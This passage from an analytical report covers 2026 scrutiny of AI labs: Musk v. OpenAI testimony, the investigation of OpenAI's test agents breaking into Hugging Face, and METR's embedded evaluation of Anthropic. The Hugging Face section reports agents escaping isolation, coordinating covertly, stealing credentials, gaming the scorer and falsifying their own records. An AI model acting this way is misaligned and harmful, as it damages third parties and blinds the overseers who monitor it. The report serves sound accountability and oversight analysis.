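Other parts of the memo had the same problem. Sutskever had written that Altman had been pushed out of the start-up investor Y Combinator for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, and her information came from a conversation with a third executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. The memo suggested people for the directors to interview, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. When asked why he had not spoken to several of the people he named, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

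This shows how little checking came before a decision to remove the head of the company, though it doesn't show that the accusations were false. Murati later gave her own account of the GPT-4 Turbo episode under oath, which is better evidence than Sutskever's version. WilmerHale may well have asked the same questions, but only its client would have heard the answers.

The witnesses had interests of their own. Sutskever held a stake in OpenAI worth billions of dollars and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. He also often said he could not remember, which is unsurprising two years after the events. Sworn testimony can be false, but readers can at least see who was speaking, what they stood to gain and how they responded when challenged.

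### The verdict

On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury found, after deliberating for about two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline, as The Decoder (2026) noted. They did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable mission, and they were not asked whether the board had been right about Altman.

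Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and The Next Web (2026) reported in mid-June that his lawyers still planned to do so. An appeal might be difficult because when the deadline passed was a question of fact, and appeals courts are reluctant to reopen such questions. Gonzalez Rogers also said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury, according to Fortune (2026).

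### Objections to relying on lawsuits

One objection is that the parties choose questions that will help them win. Musk's lawyers wanted Altman to look dishonest. OpenAI's lawyers wanted the old board to look amateurish and too friendly with Anthropic, so Eddy asked where Toner lived and how often she came to meetings in person. Neither side had much reason to establish how the deployment safety board worked or how often executives bypassed it. When Molo asked what the AI researcher Stuart Russell could discuss as an expert witness, Gonzalez Rogers said he could not discuss the risk that AI might destroy humanity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that the trial had shed light on the "flaws and outsize ambitions" of a few billionaires, which is quite different from examining how OpenAI handles risk.

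The usual reply is that two hostile sides will together cover subjects that one friendly investigator might avoid. Sutskever's deposition supports this, since Molo brought out the accusations and Eddy brought out how poorly Sutskever had checked them. The answers also stay on the record, where regulators and lawyers in other cases can use them for purposes neither side had in mind. But I don't think this fully answers the objection, because lawyers are still unlikely to ask a question that helps neither side.

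Such disclosure also depends on luck. Few people have both a grievance against an AI company and the money to pursue it through a jury trial. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring, never had to publish a record like this one. Musk's case could easily have ended sooner. The defendants twice asked Gonzalez Rogers to throw it out for missing the filing deadline, Daily Journal reported, and she refused both times because the two sides disagreed about the facts. The jury then found that Musk had sued too late, so the public heard the testimony because she had let a late claim go to trial. Still, Murati and Sutskever did not write their 2023 messages for publication, which makes the messages more useful as evidence than a company's prepared public statement.

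A third worry is that executives who fear lawsuits will write less down. Brockman's private journal became evidence, including his thoughts on whether to let Musk control OpenAI, and this may have discouraged other executives from keeping similar records. Sutskever was already cautious in 2023, when he sent his memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way" to make the discussions with the directors disappear.

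Neither example shows that lawsuits make executives write less. Sutskever was worried about leaks and about his chief executive, not about a subpoena. The Federal Reserve, which publishes transcripts of its meetings after a delay, offers better evidence on how publicity affects candour. Companies are also limited in how far they can avoid records, because they need them to run a large business and, once they expect a lawsuit, must keep the relevant ones or risk punishment by a judge. Lawyers can also ask witnesses about conversations that nobody wrote down, which is how the call with Anthropic came out. Sutskever sent his memo as a disappearing email, but copies survived, and Molo showed it to him as Exhibit 19.

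## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: investigating a company after an incident

The evidence in Musk's lawsuit came out years after the events. But about two weeks after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers were reading OpenAI's records to study what the agents had done. The public has learned much less about what people at OpenAI decided before and during the attack.

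An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. In early July, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible and looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got into its production systems and took credentials and private data. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards turned off. KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. OpenAI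 made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it the next day.

No customer could have tested the research model, so this was the kind of internal use that Stix and colleagues had worried about.

### Two reports on the same day

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR published its own investigation.

OpenAI chose its own questions and could draw on all its surviving logs, its models and its staff. The investigation took about five weeks. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers, so attorney-client privilege may protect some of what it found. OpenAI blamed "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models trained to be very persistent, and messages that drew in other agents. The report names no employees, refers to one affected service only as "Organization 1", and says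 that a review of how OpenAI responds to such incidents is still under way.

METR published a proposal for investigations like this on 28 July, a day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Investigators would ask what motives lay behind the agents' behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. Each investigation could take weeks or months.

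OpenAI accepted part of METR's proposal. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions, six of which closely match the proposal. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreement left out three subjects METR had proposed: whether the incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the agents' first improvised message boards in May and a serious attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

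Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could ask for data but could not retrieve it themselves, and they could not run the research model, which OpenAI had shut off even from its own researchers. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credit to have GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, go through the records, which were far too many for three people to read. METR found that the model's accounts were often biased in favour of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that some were deliberately false.

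The visits show why investigators need to check whether they have received everything. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts of agents' work, then about 200 more that it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR sampled messages from the agents' board and, for the 15 that concerned Hugging Face, found only three of the senders in the transcripts it had. OpenAI repeated the check with a bigger sample and estimated that METR had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a simpler, broader search and handed over about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had, bringing the share to a bit over 90%. METR learned only on this third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records, in about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the team back, but it could have stopped after the first two days.

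OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version, and cut some context about how it had trained and used the research model. METR wrote that OpenAI made no other cuts that mattered to METR's conclusions. It also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR stands by its findings, but an investigator who relies on the company's goodwill for future invitations is in a weaker position than one with a legal right of access.

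### What the agents did and what people decided

METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway, largely because they thought it would help the group cheat. It found that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The difference matters for prevention because locking up the answers would not deter an agent that wants to study the scoring. Both reports found that the agents tried to falsify records to fool the automated scorer, with little sign that they tried to fool OpenAI's staff.

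These findings are about models. METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or planned remedies, so almost everything public about the choices people made comes from OpenAI.

| Date | What OpenAI disclosed | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Whom the team told, and whether anyone acted |
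| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop | The reasons for the advice, and who accepted it |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal system, and OpenAI rebuilt it | Why leaders still did not know about the message board |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resumed | Who approved this, and what they knew |
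| 19–29 July | OpenAI traced a new alert to its agents, stopped the tests and shut down the research model and its relatives in stages | Who had the authority to stop them, and whether anyone could have done it sooner |

The decision to resume on 7 July is the most important of these. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after OpenAI had detected the behaviour. In OpenAI's defence, it had blocked the route the agents were known to have used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Someone who thought the problem was faulty software might reasonably have restarted the tests. But the responders had already linked the activity to agents communicating with each other in June, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Whether the restart was careless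 depends on how much of this the person who approved it knew.

OpenAI is more forthcoming about monitoring. Its system for reading models' written reasoning had focused more on employees' use of coding agents than on research runs like this one. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) highlights as a main finding that the company learned of the breach only a week later. OpenAI does not say in its report who had decided that research runs needed less monitoring, or whether anyone had objected.

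OpenAI also only partly explains the conditions of the test. It turned off safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability, which is a sensible reason, but it doesn't say who judged the isolation strong enough for that, or whether anyone reconsidered after agents got out in May. Among its remedies, OpenAI promises to clarify who can pause or end activity when models misbehave, which suggests that this was unclear in July. It says its internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee have reviewed the investigation and the remedies, but it doesn't disclose their advice.

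### Congress and the states

Members of Congress asked OpenAI for more information. Representative Greg Casar requested logs, and OpenAI replied on 31 August by pointing to its own publications and METR's. Casar's office called the reply insufficient because it did not include the logs. In a letter to Altman, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) raised reports that OpenAI had restricted the independent audit. It also asked whether OpenAI had kept any information from METR and Redwood, according to the questions reproduced by Capitol Releases. The letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. METR could not follow up on that claim because earlier incidents were outside its scope.

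Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Hawley opened an investigation on 10 September and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details. He sent 16 questions and a request for records, due on 1 October, and his subcommittee held its hearing the day before that deadline. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but a chief executive can decline an invitation, as Altman did, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. METR lists written testimony from its president, Chris Painter, on the incident, similar risks across the industry and how to anticipate the next one. Senators could therefore question the head of an organisation that had seen OpenAI's transcripts, but METR's agreement with OpenAI had kept it from investigating the decisions they were complaining about. The one-day hearing gave senators no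 direct access to logs, models or OpenAI's employees, and it produced arguments about liability and transparency but no official finding on the cause.

State attorneys general also have powers that METR lacked. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced on 24 August that Alabama, which had already joined other states in demanding answers, had subpoenaed OpenAI. California opened its own investigation. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico report, notes that Bonta had cleared OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier. The agreement he signed requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. An obvious question is whether that committee ever looked at a research model that OpenAI did not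 plan to release.

According to Shopifreaks, Bonta is also watching whether the wider AI industry complies with state law, including on consumer protection, data security and privacy. Whether OpenAI took reasonable care depends partly on what it knew, so the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July are likely to matter. A state that sues can use discovery to seek messages, approvals and testimony from the people involved, as well as the agents' logs.

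A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other companies' systems without permission. The group is not asking for damages. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

### How air accident investigators work

According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network compared the limits on METR to an aircraft manufacturer restricting the investigation of a crash. A commenter on the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted OpenAI to allow "NTSB-level access", referring to the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent federal agency that investigates US civil air accidents.

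The Board decides for itself what to investigate. Federal law lets the Board's staff enter premises, examine records, test parts and subpoena documents and witnesses. The manufacturer and the airline usually take part, because they know the aircraft best, but the Board runs the investigation and controls what they may say about it in public. OpenAI's engineers could have helped METR in the same way without OpenAI choosing the dates.

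The Board can listen to a full cockpit recording but may not publish the audio. It releases only the parts of the transcript that bear on the accident, and the law restricts how people suing over a crash can obtain and use the recording. A similar rule for AI companies could let investigators read employees' messages about restarting a test and publish only the relevant ones. It could also protect trade secrets, the reason OpenAI gave for many of its redactions, while letting an outsider decide what the public needs to know.

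The Board publishes factual evidence, a final report on the probable cause and recommendations to prevent another accident. It does not decide who is legally at fault, and its report cannot be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. This allows it to make plain findings about a company's management. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the Board found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Nobody has published a similar independent finding about OpenAI's restart on 7 July.

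Even with legal powers, an investigator may find that records are missing. Boeing could find no record of the panel's removal at its factory, and the aircraft had recorded over the cockpit audio from the accident. An investigator of AI companies might face worse problems, since some of OpenAI's agents tampered with their own records. Speed is another difficulty. The Board often takes a year or more to finish a report, and OpenAI already had a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, by the time Blumenthal wrote in September. But the Board normally issues a preliminary report within about a month, roughly the time METR took. An investigator of AI companies could do the same, then continue with the questions about management that METR had to leave out.

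## METR's staff inside Anthropic: what they could see and what was redacted

In August 2026, METR staff began an eleven-week stay at Anthropic, where they read internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was also investigating the Hugging Face attack at the time, for which OpenAI gave it six days on its premises. METR published its conclusions about Anthropic on 5 November, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public can see only some of the reasons for those conclusions.

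Anthropic had by then been widening METR's access for about a year.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low "sabotage risk", the danger that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic gave METR: the unredacted report, an internal team's critique of it, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's autonomy thresholds. Key employees also answered METR's questions in writing and in interviews.

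Some of this material was internal deliberation, which the public almost never sees. METR also asked Anthropic for attestations, or formal confirmations, on the points METR's conclusions depended on. It published the list of points but could not publish Anthropic's answers. Separately, it asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it.

METR read the report with and without Anthropic's cuts. It checked how much the company had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they hid anything that mattered to METR's disagreements. The cuts were small, and METR thought they were justified. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers more about the private evidence on how Opus 4 differed from an earlier model. Anthropic also fixed some of the problems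 METR had raised before publication. This is partly why an earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three and nine.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, covers a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR passed on a few of the answers, which users of Claude could not have found out for themselves. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. The scan failed on 4% of the tasks, and staff then did a basic check of those by hand. Anthropic also told METR about faults in a test of how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. The faults had probably made the model look more capable than it was, which was mildly reassuring, but they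 also made METR slightly more suspicious of the other experiments.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. METR's inside review therefore relied partly on ordinary scrutiny of the product, which isn't available for a model that a company hasn't released.

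METR (2026) was harsher in May, when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether AI could take over research and development. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own employees. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests.

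Anthropic planned to revise the report in response. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company also supplied a private supplement with an internal review and some results of its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. METR published its reviews of both versions and recommended the original one to readers. That was a good choice, because otherwise the public would have seen only the revised argument.

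### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to stop.

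This came closer to examining companies than to examining products. METR chose a four-week period and looked at whatever each company was running internally, whether or not a release was due. It wrote each company a private report, let the company decide which non-public information could be made public, and then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR had accepted such a right in some earlier agreements.

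METR disclosed a serious weakness in the agreements. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave the exercise for any reason, and METR would not reveal that it had left. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. The option to leave may also have affected the report on the companies that stayed, since an evaluator who might lose a participant has a reason to be gentle. METR admitted that it set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

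Companies could also ask METR to anonymize their information. The public might then learn that a problem existed in the industry but not which company's executives had tolerated it. One reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

### The September pledges and the October arrangement

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI companies to slow down. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access", meaning access close to that of the company's own staff doing comparable work. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei named METR as an example of such an evaluator and compared the evaluators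 to supervisors who work inside banks. He committed Anthropic to the arrangement whatever its rivals did.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same access that day. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes it, the Accord's pledge is looser than Amodei's promise, since a company can work with an evaluator without letting it see much. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors may satisfy the Accord but fall short of what Altman promised.

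On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company computers, workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that the company could still require them to remove some sensitive findings.

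Access of this kind could extend to a company's deliberations. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic writes that embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk directly to employees. The case for embedding evaluators is strongest for internal deployment. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research repeats its earlier warning about internal use and adds that a test just before release can't show whether the company's monitoring covers every use, or how staff respond to a warning. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do the work itself, but OpenAI's experience in July supports it.

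### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

METR's longest study at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October, starting a month before Amodei's pledge, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's fuller list, which includes scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping, and its forecasts for a future model.

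A company that uses AI to build better AI may move faster than its own safety work, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for this. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the version in force since July. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase. In April, whether Mythos met a very similar threshold had been a close call.

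METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions. It was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The published calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny gives these estimates of how fast the score has grown since October 2025:

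| Method | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | Between 1.1 and 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggested that the figure in the last row may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

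METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, AI would account for roughly 0.8 of the extra year. Neither number is a direct measurement, and METR thought other causes had probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025.

METR's access let it compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would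 have told readers more than "less than two".

In Anthropic's defence, it had also written privately that its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence was consistent with what the company believed. But a reader would have thought Anthropic was surer than it was about the number that the threshold depends on. The wording of a risk report is an internal decision, and it was consequential here, but even thorough testing of Claude could not have revealed the difference between the public wording and Anthropic's private view.

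In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the longer study, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, read its public version and concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

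### What a reader can conclude without most of the evidence

Anthropic had a contractual right to redact any non-public information before publication. In return, METR could say whether Anthropic had used that right and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with such a statement. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions.

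Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, because a detailed account of what makes research faster could help rivals speed up too, increasing the danger METR was studying. Publishing one would also have lost Anthropic a commercial advantage in the month it sold shares to the public. Outsiders can't tell how much each consideration mattered without reading the redacted passages.

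METR included a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It wrote that the table and the notes in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. This is much better than redacting without notice, since readers know which parts of the argument are missing and can ask for them. Mowshowitz noticed that one missing part was the analysis of bottlenecks that might prevent AI from speeding up research any further. METR reported finding no clear bottleneck. That finding matters a great deal for what happens next, but readers have to take it largely on trust.

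The published figures show that progress has probably sped up. They are much weaker evidence that Anthropic has passed a threshold of two, because the estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. Any stronger conclusion relies on METR's reading of evidence that others can't see.

That reading involved a lot of judgement. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to interpret it as a whole. Readers therefore have to trust METR to have weighed ambiguous evidence well, not just to have reported it accurately, as they would if Anthropic had cut a single measurement. A second expert might have weighed the evidence differently. Few people even inside METR could check its reading. METR (2026) sorts information from companies into six levels of confidentiality, and Cotra had not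 seen the unredacted report.

METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast may be welcome to a company about to go public, and Amodei had already been warning about the speed of AI progress. A reader therefore shouldn't treat it as an admission against the company's interest. The finding about the August wording is more persuasive because Anthropic gained nothing from it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the company did not immediately comment on the study.

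Someone with legal powers could look at the redacted material. Mowshowitz was willing to accept heavy redactions if that was the only way to get a report, but he still wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

### How independent METR is

Four days after Amodei's essay, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. Gyges based part of the argument on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts people from those companies. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from an examination of Anthropic, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public.

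Gyges also objects to METR's finances. METR takes donations and refuses payment from AI companies, but acknowledges that the companies give it tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. It used free tokens from Anthropic for much of its data analysis in the autumn study. Gyges regards tokens worth millions of dollars as payment in another form. Gyges is also worried about METR's donors. According to Gyges, the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving once funded the organisation that METR grew out of, and more recently METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone expected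 the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

Another objection is that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The last is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and with it any authority METR has.

METR's published work answers some of this. In May it said that Anthropic's evidence did not support an important safety conclusion, and in November it criticised how Anthropic had described its own progress. A reviewer who only wanted to please its friends would not have published either criticism. The tokens may also matter less than Gyges thinks. METR's *Updates* record that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could presumably manage without the tokens. But new donations can't settle the concern about donors unless the new donors have no stake in Anthropic.

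METR's team is large enough for some tasks but not others. Two or three people with the right documents were enough to compare two versions of a risk report. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses. But a group that size could not be expected to notice every questionable decision in a company of thousands. METR has in the past denied that it was an auditor or provided real oversight, which suggests that when Amodei compared it with bank supervisors, he gave it a larger role than it had claimed.

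In the reviews described here, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence but agreed each time that the risk was low. It may well have been right, but these reviews don't show whether METR would stay independent in the hardest case, a public disagreement about the risk itself just before a release worth billions of dollars. Gyges's point about authority would matter most in that case. Anthropic let METR's criticism stand in May, but METR has admitted that its relationships with companies influenced the Frontier Risk Report.

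More independence would not help much if evaluators lacked good methods. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported doubts about both the science of these evaluations and the evaluators' independence. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

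### Paying Accenture

The conflict of interest is clearer with Anthropic's other embedded evaluator, the large consulting firm Accenture. On 18 September Anthropic announced that Accenture would examine its models, look for signs of misaligned behaviour and test its safeguards. Faculty, a specialist AI business within Accenture, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

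Anthropic pays Accenture directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is therefore both a supplier to and a major customer of the company it evaluates. Anthropic wrote in its October announcement that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, and Accenture does not seem to fully meet that standard.

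Anthropic acknowledged the payment problem, saying that the money ought to come from a shared fund or from government but that neither source existed yet. A billion dollars over five years would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of around $70 billion. Brundage and colleagues worried about audit firms that depend on a few big clients. Accenture as a whole does not depend on Anthropic, though the people at Faculty who do the work may be more concerned about losing the contract.

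Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators. The public can therefore expect to learn more from METR, a nonprofit that takes no fee, than from the firm Anthropic pays.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Both Amodei's essay and Anthropic's October announcement compare embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Some government examiners work on site year-round at the largest American banks. Like METR's team, they have desks, access to systems and daily contact with staff, but their legal position is very different.

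| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Federal law gives them a right to examine the bank's affairs | Anthropic invited METR and can end the arrangement |
| Questions | They can question people under oath, and obstructing them is a crime | Staff can decline to answer |
| Corrections | Regulators can order changes, impose fines and remove managers | METR can recommend changes |
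| Publication | Findings are secret, apart from most formal enforcement orders | METR publishes its conclusions, subject to redactions |

Gyges is right that bank regulators' position is nothing like METR's, but goes too far in saying that they send people to prison, which only a court can do. Examiners mostly write up problems that the bank has to fix, and their agency can take stronger action if it doesn't.

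The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its money from fees that those banks pay. This creates less of a conflict of interest than Anthropic's contract with Accenture, because a bank cannot pick its examiners or dismiss them for a bad report. A bank can change regulators by switching to a state charter, but that is a large step.

METR's arrangement has one clear advantage over bank examination, which is that it can inform the public about what a company is deciding. A bank normally may not publish its own examination report or its confidential rating, and an examiner who leaks them can face prosecution. There are good reasons for this secrecy, since bank staff may speak more freely and news of a weakness could make depositors rush to withdraw their money. But as a result, examiners mainly inform the government, and the public usually learns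 what they knew only after something has gone badly wrong.

Silicon Valley Bank is the best-known recent example. The bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve, which had supervised it, published a critical review of its own work and released records that it would normally have kept secret. The review, led by the Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that examiners had failed to appreciate how serious the bank's weaknesses were as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the ones they found.

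The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed problems with how it managed the risk of rising interest rates but issued no formal findings about them. At one point the bank changed the assumptions in its models, which made the risk look smaller without removing it. In the summer of 2022 supervisors lowered the bank's rating and began to prepare an enforcement action. They were still working on it when the bank collapsed the following March.

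Barr's review partly blamed the Fed's culture. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. They had legal power but still acted too slowly, and such power does not remove the social pressure that worries Gyges either. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, studied the New York Fed's supervision at the request of its president and found its examiners too deferential to the banks.

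Legal powers can still be useful. Confidentiality hides the cases in which examiners got a bank to fix a problem, so the known failures probably make bank supervision look less effective than it is. But Silicon Valley Bank shows that an outsider can have full access, find the right problems and still not get them corrected in time. METR would have fewer options in that position. It could not have ordered Anthropic to change the wording of its August risk report, and readers learned about the difference in November, after Anthropic had released newer models.

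## OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors

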